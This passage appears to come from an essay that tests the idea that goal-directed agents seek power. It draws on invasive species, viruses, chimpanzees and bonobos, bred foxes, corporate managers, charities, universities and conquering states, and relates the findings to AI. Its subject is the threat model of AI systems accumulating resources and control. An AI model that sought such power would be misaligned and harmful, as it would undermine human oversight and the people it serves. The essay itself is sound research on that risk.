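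The six classes do not include colonizers. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, citing a projection that 90 per cent of minority languages will die out, but decided that much of this was assimilation rather than extinction. That is a fair reason to leave the case out of an estimate of extinction but a poor one to leave it out of an estimate of control, because a people can lose its land and government to newcomers and still survive.

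## What evolved organisms show

Organisms can expand in two ways. Duckweed can cover a pond within weeks because each plant buds off new ones, though the plants have no goal of covering it. Male chimpanzees who walk in single file along the border of their territory, looking for a lone chimpanzee from a neighbouring group, seem more like they are carrying out a plan. Both kinds of expansion bring control over resources, but only the second could show that pursuing goals leads to power-seeking.

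### How often species spread when they get the chance

People have carried thousands of species to places those species could never have reached alone, and biologists have recorded what happened to many of them. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter summarized the early records in what they called the tens rule. Under this rule, as Pearson (2024) explains it in *Biological Invasions*, about 10 per cent of arriving species survive in the wild, about 10 per cent of the survivors establish a self-sustaining population, and about 10 per cent of those become pests, or about one in every thousand species that arrive.

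Later counts found far more successes. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. Of the species that people had introduced to the other continent, about half established themselves and about half of those spread, or roughly one in four overall. But people had introduced only about 5 per cent of the native species, so those that spread were little more than 1 per cent of the full list. The one-in-four rate is more relevant to AI, because the worry concerns systems that have an opportunity to expand.

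*Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) pooled 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. On average, about 50 per cent of vertebrates and 25 per cent of plants and invertebrates passed each step. Harm is measured separately from spread and varies widely from place to place. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) found that in places with good records, between 7 and 34 per cent of established foreign plants did damage, with higher rates on islands than on mainlands.

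Even these counts probably miss some failures, since a small group of birds that dies in its first winter may leave no record. The starling is now abundant across the United States, but *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* describes a release of 35 pairs around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892 that evidently failed. One writer had reported that the birds were multiplying, but another later dated the first starling in Oregon to 1943.

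The species that succeed are not a random sample either. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that people are far more likely to introduce mammals that breed prolifically and for many years. Among introduced mammals, those that bred more, and those that people released in greater numbers or more often, were also more likely to establish themselves and spread. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (2006), the only generally strong predictor of success that Jeschke and Strayer knew of was how much effort people had put into the introduction. Effort matters so much because each extra pair released is another chance to found a population. If each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance, ten pairs would found at least one population 40 per cent of the time, and a hundred pairs would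 do so more than 99 per cent of the time, even if the animals were identical.

Organisms therefore often expand when they get the chance, though they also often fail. Their expansion depends mainly on producing many offspring and being carried by people. Dandelions would have spread just as far even if pursuing goals did not tend to make any agent seek power, so their spread is not evidence that it does.

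### Restraint and greed in a virus

On the competition view, agents that expand should displace agents that hold back. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues showed that this depends on how the competitors move. They kept the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it, in a large network of small, separate populations.

A virus that gets in and out of its hosts quickly beats a slower strain in the same population, because it reaches more of the shared hosts first. But it also wipes out the hosts sooner, so it produces fewer viruses in the end. Kerr's group called the fast strains rapacious and the slow ones prudent. Prudent viruses came to dominate when the organisms could move only between neighbouring populations, but rapacious viruses evolved when the organisms could move anywhere in the network.

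Local movement puts the rapacious strain at a disadvantage because it uses up nearby hosts quickly. Its descendants are soon surrounded by dead bacteria and other rapacious viruses, while prudent viruses elsewhere still have live hosts nearby. Long-distance movement removes this disadvantage because some of the rapacious viruses reach fresh hosts before the old ones run out. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, theorists broadly agree that restricted movement favours milder pathogens for reasons like these.

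In *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) looked for the genetic difference between the strains and found that mutations at a single place in the virus's DNA made it more virulent. These mutations were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive, and the explanation involves no goal, plan or desire to dominate.

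Whether restraint evolves can depend on which competitors are present, as well as on how far organisms move. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of *E. coli*: one that makes a poison, one that is sensitive to it, and one that resists it. The poisoner kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the poisoner. If the resistant strain grows faster, it removes the poisoner that was keeping the sensitive strain in check, and the sensitive strain then displaces the resistant one. The resistant bacteria evolved restraint when they could migrate only to neighbouring wells and the other two strains were present. They became stronger competitors when migration was unrestricted or when they lived alone.

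So we can't predict that agents will become greedy just from knowing that they compete. To predict that competition will make AI systems expansionist, we would also need to know how freely the systems can spread and whether a system that exhausts a shared resource is harmed as a result.

### Chimpanzees that take land

The clearest non-human case of conquest comes from the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that the Ngogo group killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen of the victims lived in one area to the northeast. In 2009 the Ngogo group moved into that area and enlarged its territory by 22 per cent.

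The extra land seems to have increased both births and infant survival. Females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 per cent to 8 per cent. Better fruiting doesn't explain the change, because the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before. But this was a single expansion by one unusually large group, with no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed.

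The chimpanzees coordinate their attacks and show some regard for risk. John Mitani, one of the researchers, explained in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* that a killing often involves 10 to 20 chimpanzees, who first isolate a single neighbour. Primatologists distinguish this planned, goal-directed aggression from reactive aggression, which is a quick response to a threat or frustration.

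But chimpanzees could plan an attack without planning to gain territory. Nothing in the Ngogo record shows that the males killed their neighbours to use the land the following year, let alone to have more surviving infants. An inherited readiness to attack outnumbered strangers would have had the same result, and the extra infants would have helped to pass that readiness on. Humans and chimpanzees are also among only a handful of species whose members routinely cooperate to kill members of other groups, according to Kevin Langergraber, another of the researchers, in ASU News' *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025).

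### Bonobos as a test of intelligence

Zador and LeCun compared males and females of the same species to argue that intelligence doesn't make animals domineering. Chimpanzees and bonobos allow a similar test between species, because they are each other's closest living relatives and seem to be about equally clever. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) gave both species a wide range of problems. Bonobos did better at understanding what others perceive and intend, and chimpanzees at using tools and understanding physical causes.

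*Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* suggests that even these differences could come from what each species attends to and cares about, rather than from ability. Wild bonobos rarely use tools, for instance, but *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* reports that they can invent tool use to get hidden food, plan it and pass it on.

Recent data have made it harder to defend the long-held view that chimpanzees are warlike and bonobos peaceful. One explanation for this contrast was the self-domestication hypothesis, that natural selection worked against aggressive male bonobos much as a breeder works against aggressive dogs. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) draws on observations of 12 male bonobos and 14 male chimpanzees in the wild. The bonobos were involved in aggressive acts 2.8 times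 as often as the chimpanzees, and the gap was slightly larger for acts involving physical contact. In both species the more aggressive males mated more.

Fieldworkers at two other sites found the opposite for physical aggression, which was higher in chimpanzee males. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) then compared 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Groups of the same species differed widely, which may explain why field studies of a few groups disagree. Zoo studies can't settle the question of conquest, because zoo groups never meet rival groups.

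The species differ more clearly in how they use aggression. In Mouginot and colleagues' data, 13 per cent of male chimpanzees' aggressive acts involved a coalition, compared with 1 per cent for male bonobos. Among bonobos, females form most of the coalitions, usually against males. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,786 conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities. The males, though larger, gave way in 61 per cent of them, and the figure ranged from 18 per cent in one community in one year to 100 per cent in another. Females ranked higher where they formed coalitions more often. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* reports that this link doesn't hold across primates in general, so coalitions may be an unusual route to power for females outside bonobos.

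Bonobos therefore seek control over one another, but no one has seen them kill neighbours and take their land. When groups meet, they often feed and groom together, sometimes for days. When Mouginot and colleagues' results appeared, the anthropologist Brian Hare, a leading proponent of the self-domestication hypothesis, conceded in The New York Times (2024) that parts of the hypothesis needed refinement, but he maintained that chimpanzees, unlike bonobos, commit murder.

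A few months later, a bonobo infant died after a clash between two groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how several females and a male attacked a mother from the other group, who became separated from her 52-day-old daughter. Members of the attackers' group carried the infant around until she died the next day. The researchers think her death was a by-product of the attack, since no one saw the attackers target her and the female who ended up with her tried to look after her. Hare's contrast still holds, but encounters between bonobo groups are evidently less safe than people had thought.

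Like Zador and LeCun's elephants, chimpanzees and bonobos are evidence against the idea that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking. A more promising explanation is that chimpanzees gain more from conquest than bonobos do. Bryon and colleagues summarise the usual account, in which food is patchier where chimpanzees live, while bonobos have a steadier supply and don't share it with gorillas. This explanation fits instrumental convergence, but it fits the evolved-drive view equally well, because selection would favour a stronger drive where land is worth more. Comparing two species of similar intelligence also can't show what happens when intelligence increases enormously, which is the case that matters for AI.

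### Foxes that people bred for tameness

Breeders can select animals for low aggression, a choice no one makes in the wild. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began doing this with silver foxes in 1959, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment for decades. They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, where most foxes snapped at people or shrank from them. Staff tested how each pup reacted when a person offered it food and tried to touch it. They bred only from the tamest animals, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes, and they limited contact with people so that any change would come from inheritance.

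By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked their handlers as dogs do. These foxes, which the researchers called the elite, made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after about forty years. Belyaev's group also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and its pups stayed aggressive even when tame mothers raised them.

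Belyaev thought that selecting foxes for tameness had also produced the white patches, floppy ears and curly tails seen in some of them. Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues later traced the stock to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found that some of these traits already existed there. Belyaev had therefore not started with wild animals, and the earlier breeding may have made quick results easier to get. Lord and her colleagues did not deny that selection had made the foxes tamer.

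The experiment shows that an outside selector can sharply reduce an evolved form of aggression within a human lifetime. How far this applies to AI depends on whether AI development resembles domestication, which is disputed, as described earlier.

But the staff selected foxes for how they treated people, not for giving up resources. A fox that enjoys being stroked may still take another fox's food, just as many friendly dogs growl when someone approaches their bowl. Mouginot and colleagues similarly note that dogs show less coalitionary aggression between groups than wolves do, but not less of every kind of aggression within the group. The tame foxes also gave up nothing by being friendly, since only friendly foxes could breed on this farm. A closer test of power-seeking would be to breed from foxes that leave spare food for others, then see whether their descendants also claim less space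 or give up a good den more readily.

### Offspring as the measure of success

Organisms differ from the other three sources because their traits last only if they are passed on through reproduction. Control over land or rivals helps a trait spread only if it leads to more descendants. Wood and colleagues estimate that a female at Ngogo who lived to 50 would have 7.4 offspring that reached age three under the conditions after the expansion, compared with 2.2 under the earlier conditions. In Kerr's network with local movement, greater greed led to fewer descendants, and restraint spread instead. An AI system that controls more money or computing power doesn't automatically have successors that resemble it, so neither result applies directly to AI.

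Most organisms also don't plan, so their large number counts for less as evidence. Bacteria would multiply whether or not goal pursuit produces power-seeking (X in the earlier examples), so their spread has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The few animals that can plan also have evolved drives, which could lead them to seek power even if X is false. If such an animal would seek power with probability 0.9 when X is true and 0.8 when X is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and seeing the animal seek power raises the probability of X from 0.5 to only 0.53.

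Animals that gather something they could not have evolved to want would be better evidence. In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe found that chimpanzees would work for poker chips once they had learned to exchange the chips for food, and would save up several before spending them. Chimpanzees can't have inherited a desire for poker chips, so they were pursuing the chips as a means to get food. But saving a handful of chips to buy grapes is very different from taking more than the task requires.

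## What corporations and other organizations show

The people who run companies may have inherited a wish to run bigger ones, although a company itself can't have inherited a wish to own refineries. So a company might expand because growth serves its owners' goal, usually profit, because its managers want more to manage, or because its competitors would otherwise destroy it. Economists have spent decades trying to separate the first two reasons, since shareholders lose money when managers expand a firm for their own benefit.

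### Why managers might want a bigger company

In 1959 the economist William Baumol proposed that large firms with few competitors try to maximize their sales, as long as profit meets an acceptable minimum. Suppose a firm that sells *q* units can charge 100 − *q* for each, and each unit costs 60 to make. Profit is highest at 20 units, which sell for 80 each, so the firm earns 400 on sales of 1,600. If shareholders will accept a profit of 300, a manager who cares about sales will make 30 units and sell them at 70, raising sales to 2,100. The last ten units make the firm larger than the owners' goal requires and reduce their profit by a quarter.

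Chirat (2020) explains in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* that Baumol gave two kinds of reason for expecting this. First, a firm with falling sales loses market power and the goodwill of customers, retailers and investors. Second, managers' pay and the range of activities they control depend more directly on the firm's size than on its profit. Only the first reason would still apply if managers cared solely about the owners' interests.

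The economist John Kenneth Galbraith read an early draft and objected that Baumol's managers cared about sales when setting prices but about profit when choosing investments. Baumol conceded that the two couldn't both come first, and in a 1962 version of the model he treated profit as a means to growth. Galbraith later argued that managers also need profit to stay independent, because outsiders are more likely to interfere when a company has low earnings or losses. If so, managers who don't care about profit for its own sake still have reason to pursue it, which is instrumental convergence, although the final goals are the managers' and not the company's.

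The best-known version of the theory is in Jensen (1986), *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. Jensen was a leading figure in agency theory, the study of conflicts between owners and the managers who act for them. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

Jensen's argument concerns free cash flow, the money left over once a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but paying it out leaves managers with fewer resources under their control and makes them raise money from investors more often, which exposes them to more scrutiny. Managers' pay also tends to rise with sales, and a company that rewards its middle managers with promotions has to keep growing to create new positions.

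Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and consumption then fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring for oil, although Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent yielded oil worth 90 cents or less. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Investors seem to have noticed, because oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, while other industrial firms' tended to rise when they announced more investment.

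The example is better evidence of waste than of motive. Managers who expected oil prices to keep rising would also have drilled, and Jensen attributes the failed acquisitions partly to bad luck and inexperience. He also cites Gordon Donaldson's study of 12 large American firms, which is more direct evidence of motive. Donaldson concluded that their managers tried to maximize the purchasing power available to them rather than the value of the firm.

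Growth can also make a manager harder to replace. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management entrenchment* describes chief executives who expand a firm in directions that suit their own talents. Suppose an executive would earn one percentage point more on the firm's assets than any successor could. Replacing that executive would cost the owners $10 million a year at a firm with $1 billion in assets, and $50 million at one with $5 billion. The executive can therefore demand more from the owners of the larger firm.

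### What managers did when the law protected them

One check on managers is the hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed "business combination" laws that made such takeovers harder. Unless the board had agreed beforehand, a buyer who acquired a large block of shares had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling off its assets. If managers want to run bigger companies and fear of a takeover was holding them back, they should have expanded their companies once these laws protected them.

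In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested this prediction. They compared factories in the same area, since states with and without the laws might have economies that differed in other ways. This was possible because each law applied to companies registered in the state, wherever their factories were. Delaware's 1988 law, for example, covered a New York factory owned by a Delaware company but not a nearby one owned by a Californian company. The two factories shared a local economy, so a difference in how they changed after 1988 probably came from the law. The full analysis used about 224,000 annual records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

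| Outcome | Estimated change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up 1.3% |
| Wages in head offices and similar sites | Up about 4% |
| Staff in head offices and similar sites | Up about 9–12% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | Down 2.5 points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance that a firm builds or buys a plant | Down 1.9 points, from about 6.5% |
| Number of plants per firm | No clear change (−0.7%) |
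| Firm's capital stock | No clear change (+2.2%) |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 points, from about 21% |

Managers protected from takeovers opened and closed fewer plants, paid their workers more and earned less for shareholders. Bertrand and Mullainathan found only one sign of empire-building, which was growth in head-office staff. They suggest that the average manager prefers a quiet life, and so avoids both the union fight that comes with closing a plant and the work of opening one.

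Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates rule out a large expansion but not a modest one. Given the margin of error, the change in a typical protected firm's capital stock could have been anywhere from a fall of about 2 per cent to a rise of nearly 7. Some earlier research supported the empire-building theory with studies of acquisitions, which found that the deals investors liked least came from managers who owned little of their own firm. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that a sample of acquisitions contains too many empire-builders. The same selection effect makes Standard Oil a poor guide to the typical company.

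Later work casts doubt on the experiment itself. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that older state laws had given most of these firms strong protection until the Supreme Court struck down one of those laws in 1982. Most of the firms were therefore already protected during much of the period treated as unprotected. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven outcomes from other studies of the laws, and four of the effects disappeared once they accounted for such complications.

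Baker (2025) goes further in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. Using newer statistical methods, Baker found little evidence that the state laws consistently changed what firms did. By the mid-1980s, Delaware's courts had approved the "poison pill", which lets a board make a takeover ruinously expensive by issuing new shares to everyone except the unwanted buyer. A board can adopt one within a day, so the state laws may have added little.

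If Baker is right, the experiment is weak evidence both for the quiet life and against empire-building. Managers whose position barely changed had no new opportunity to expand, so their failure to expand doesn't show what they wanted.

*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* found that under the same laws, wages and overheads rose and performance fell only in industries with weak competition. If the result survives Baker's criticism, it suggests that competition keeps managers from becoming lazy or generous, but not that it forces them to expand.

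### Owners who would rather stay small

Large corporations with professional managers are a small minority of firms. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used surveys of American entrepreneurs taken just before they started their businesses. Most had little desire to grow big, and few planned to introduce a new idea or enter an unserved market. The typical small business owner is a plumber, lawyer, estate agent, shopkeeper or restaurant owner who intends to provide a familiar service to existing customers. About half the owners gave non-financial benefits, such as flexible hours or being their own boss, as a main reason for starting.

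These owners answered the survey before they could have failed to build a chain. Owners asked after twenty years of running a small shop may claim they never wanted a chain to explain why they don't have one.

Their modest plans don't refute instrumental convergence, because an owner who wants flexible hours has good reason to avoid the extra work and employees that come with a second restaurant. But the survey does undermine the claim that firms in general seek power, since a randomly chosen American firm probably has an owner with no wish to expand. A randomly chosen dollar of corporate assets is far more likely to belong to a giant, because ambitious firms that succeed end up with most of the assets. For predicting AI, the sample of firms is better evidence of how often agents want power, and the sample of assets is better evidence of who ends up holding it.

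### Organizations without owners

Charities, universities and government agencies have no shareholders. A charity may have money left over, but it cannot pay the surplus out as dividends. If companies accumulated resources only for profit, these organizations should show much less interest in doing so.

The US National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis is a famous case because it achieved its goal. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and volunteers raised money for it a dime at a time. By 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS, although tuberculosis, cancer and several other diseases were greater threats to public health. In 1955 Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective. The foundation could have closed once it had cared for its remaining patients. Instead it looked for another purpose, and in 1958 its leaders chose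 birth defects and arthritis. It still exists, as the March of Dimes.

The sociologist David Sills had studied its volunteers in *The Volunteers*, published in 1957, a year before the change. When he wrote, the organization had nearly finished its work but had not yet settled on its next task.

An agent that wanted resources only to defeat polio should have given them up once polio was beaten. The foundation kept its fundraising network, which fits the view that the people in an organization come to value it for its own sake. But they may also have cared about sick children all along and started with polio, in which case the network was still useful for a goal they hadn't yet reached. The historical record doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

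The foundation's leaders could propose a new cause, but the foundation needed the public's consent to survive. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* reports that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support when it first broadened its mission, and that it recovered after narrowing its focus to birth defects.

Other organizations have also outlived their original purpose. The Townsend Movement campaigned in the 1930s for a pension of $200 a month for older Americans, and Messinger described how its organization adapted after the movement declined. But people tell such stories because the organizations lasted, and others have closed as planned. The Julius Rosenwald Fund, which helped to build thousands of schools for Black children in the American South, closed in 1948 after spending its money. Rosenwald had required it to close within 25 years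 of his death, and it did so early.

Universities rarely have an end date, and some have accumulated enormous endowments. In 1990 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why they invest so much money instead of spending it on teaching and research. The common answer, fairness to future students, is less convincing if incomes keep growing. At 2 per cent a year, students 35 years from now will be twice as rich as today's, so saving for them takes from the poorer generation. A reserve for hard times is a better reason, but it doesn't obviously require a fund that keeps growing. Hansmann also considered whether endowments protect a university's reputation and independence, and whether they serve the people who run the university.

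Universities plausibly build large endowments to gain independence, the same motive Galbraith attributed to corporate managers. A large endowment lets a university refuse a donor's conditions or survive a cut in government funding, but it doesn't give the university much control over anyone else. Universities are therefore stronger evidence for the part of the definition of power-seeking that concerns accumulating resources than for the part that concerns control over others, which is what worries people about AI.

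Government agencies have a reputation for being permanent, much of which comes from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. He reported in 1976 that 148 of the 175 US federal bodies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. This method misses every agency that began and ended between those dates. In 2002 David Lewis instead tracked agencies created after 1946 from the year they began, and found that well over half had ended by 1997. Agencies were more likely to end when politicians who opposed them gained power. Lewis's count may overstate how often an agency's work stops, since another agency can take over its staff and duties.

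Many of the agencies that ended had presumably tried to survive, but Congress and the president could abolish them whatever their officials wanted. Their endings are therefore evidence about outside restraint more than about motive.

### How money becomes political power, and the reverse

Corporations can sometimes change the rules that restrain them. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Zingales warns of a "Medici vicious circle", in which a company uses its wealth to gain political influence, then uses that influence to gain more wealth. The name refers to the banking family that came to dominate Florence in the fifteenth century.

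The takeover laws are a small example. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law, and that the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. The company behind such a law typically feared a takeover. Its managers used its political influence to make themselves more secure, and they could do this whether they wanted to expand the company or have a quiet life.

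A simple sum shows what determines how far the circle goes. Suppose each extra dollar a company has buys enough influence to bring in another *k* dollars, which buy more influence in turn. The original dollar eventually becomes

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, the company ends up with two dollars, and if *k* is 0.9, it ends up with ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the sum stops it.

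According to CFA Institute's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm (Digest Summary)* (2018), Zingales thinks the strength of the circle depends on six factors outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of judges and prosecutors, and campaign finance laws. These would change *k* in the sum above. For example, when a newspaper exposes a law that someone bought, it becomes harder to buy another.

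Size matters because a large company has more to spend and more to gain. In 2015, ten of the world's thirty largest companies and governments by revenue were companies, and each took in more than the government of Switzerland, Norway or Russia. The comparison exaggerates corporate power, since a supermarket chain, for example, passes most of its revenue on to suppliers. Zingales also notes that even the largest companies lack the legal power to wage war or detain people, though some may be able to get governments to do it for them.

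Governments can also influence corporations. AIER, an American think tank, replied that Zingales had overlooked governments taking effective control of corporations. A large company is useful to a government, which can threaten it with regulation or reward it with contracts. The company may then grow more powerful while its managers have less say over how it uses that power.

### Profit, charters and dissolution

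The most distinctive feature of corporations is the pressure to make profit for shareholders. This is less strictly a legal duty than people often say. American courts seldom overrule directors who made a business decision honestly and with reasonable care, and Baker notes that some states explicitly let boards consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Incentives probably matter more than the law, since executives often receive shares as part of their pay, and shareholders can vote directors out or sell to someone who will.

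Profit has no natural limit, so corporations may seek more power than agents with limited goals would, including AI systems with such goals. Charities and universities can also accumulate resources and outlive their purposes, which suggests that neither requires a profit motive. They are less useful for explaining why companies buy up their rivals, since charities seldom do this.

The law also creates corporations and can limit what they do. In the early nineteenth century, American states often wrote limits on a company's purpose, capital and lifespan into its charter. States later competed for companies' fees by relaxing the rules. New Jersey began letting companies own shares in other companies, and in 1899 Standard Oil reorganized there as a holding company. The original limits failed partly because a company could choose which state's rules applied to it.

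Governments can also break up corporations. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. By then competition had reduced its share of refining to about two-thirds. Rockefeller kept his stake in each of the new companies and became richer as their shares rose. Standard Oil fought the case for years, but it could not defy the order once it lost. Few companies have ever had the means to do so, although the East India Company had an army.

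## What states and colonizers show

Counting the East India Company as a corporation, a state and a colonizer turns one piece of evidence into three. The same problem affects most of the history of colonization, because most colonizers were states, such as Spain and France, or companies chartered by states. Some colonizers, however, had neither a state nor a charter. In 1835, for example, about 900 Māori landed in the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, killed some of the Moriori who lived there and enslaved the rest.

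Colonizers therefore add less than a fully independent fourth source would. They are more useful for comparing how the same agent treats weak and strong opponents. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. Twenty years later its traders in Japan accepted confinement to a small artificial island off Nagasaki and regularly travelled to the shogun's court to pay homage. The company wanted profitable trade in both places, but only the shogun was strong enough to destroy its trading post.

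### Whether states expand when they can

If strong states always expanded when they could, every region would end up under one ruler unless something stopped them. In Waltz's balance-of-power theory, other states resist whichever one becomes too strong. He thought this held in every age, but his evidence came mostly from modern Europe.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested balance-of-power theory on eight older or non-European cases, including Assyria, ancient India, the rise of Rome and the Warring States of China. They found that a single state repeatedly came to dominate the others. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that balanced and dominated systems were about equally common in the book's survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. Europe is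 unusual in that no single state ever dominated it for long. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the subject concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why resistance fails. Suppose any two of a rising power's three neighbours could stop it together. Each would rather leave the fighting to the other two, and if all three do, nobody fights. They may also disagree about which state is the real threat, and the rising power can bribe some of them to stay out. An empire's own administration often limits its size, since rulers can hold only as much land as they can govern. Better methods of government have sometimes let empires grow quickly.

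These results support the view that some state in a region will often expand as far as it can. They are much weaker evidence about the typical state, because one conqueror can absorb many neighbours that never wanted more land. Kaufman and colleagues also assume that states tend to expand, following earlier theorists who saw power as a means to security. They tested whether other states stop the strongest one, so their findings can't show how many states wanted to expand.

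China is a problem for the claim that states expand whenever they can. After the unification of 221 BC, its rulers were usually far stronger than their neighbours, yet with a few exceptions they didn't try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan. They exchanged gifts for tribute and expected envoys to perform ceremonies of submission. But a state can seek power over its neighbours without taking their land. Korea's kings ran their own country, for example, but could not safely defy the Chinese emperor. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and a ruler who already has that control may gain little by governing the other state directly.

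### States that gave power up

Some states can no longer sustain all the power they hold, so we can see whether they give any of it up. MacDonald and Parent (2011) studied great powers in this position in *Graceful Decline?*. They counted a state as in acute decline if it fell at least one place in the ranking of great powers by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. They found eighteen cases since 1870.

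Declining powers usually retrenched, meaning that they cut their commitments to fit their means. They did so in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases, depending on how strictly retrenchment is defined, and those declining faster cut more. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center summary by the same two researchers, reports that over five years declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1 per cent. Military spending rose by 2.2 per cent in declining powers and 8.4 per cent in the rest. Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely to start a dispute with another state.

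This is hard to reconcile with the view that states hold on to power for its own sake, or with a simple version of the competition view, on which states must expand or disappear. MacDonald and Parent argue that competition harms states that take on more than they can sustain, so it can favour retreat.

A state that retrenches may still want power, however. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and then brought battleships home from Asia, largely because it was worried about Germany. It gave up some control in Asia to protect what mattered more elsewhere. MacDonald and Parent recommend retrenchment partly because it can restore a state's position. Six of the fifteen powers that retrenched regained their former rank, while none of the three that didn't retrench did. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. If each of the three had also had a 40 per cent chance of recovering, all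 three would still have failed about 22 per cent of the time.

### Large conquests and small seizures

States once routinely took territory from one another. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, observed that attempts to change borders by force had declined markedly over the previous half century, and connected this decline with a norm, or shared belief, that states should not take one another's land.

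Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used a more complete set of conquest attempts and found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. More recently, states have tended to seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war over it. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the victim is less likely to fight back.

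Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 followed this method in that Russian troops took it quickly and with very little shooting. But it was unusual because Crimea had about two million inhabitants and Ukrainian forces were stationed there. Many of the places in Altman's category are far less valuable than Crimea, and it isn't obvious why any state would risk a war for them.

*Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that neither the land's value nor the ethnicity of its inhabitants usually explains these seizures. People often seize territory to be seen doing it, frequently because it helps the careers of military officers. An officer who plants a flag on a disputed ridge may win a promotion, while the whole country bears the risk of war.

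If this is right, many small conquests are poor evidence for instrumental convergence in states. The land may not serve the government's goals. It does serve the officer's goals, but the officer has an evolved human interest in status, so the seizure is hard to distinguish from the empire-building that economists suspected in company managers.

### Norms, costs and fear of war

Three common explanations for why states conquer less than they used to are that they think conquest is wrong, that they no longer benefit from it, and that they fear the war it could start. Small seizures help to distinguish between these explanations. Taking an empty island breaks the norm against conquest just as taking a province does, so if the norm were the main reason for the decline, small seizures should have declined too. Altman finds that seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended areas haven't declined,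 and concludes that conquest declined because war did, as states avoided aggression that was likely to lead to war.

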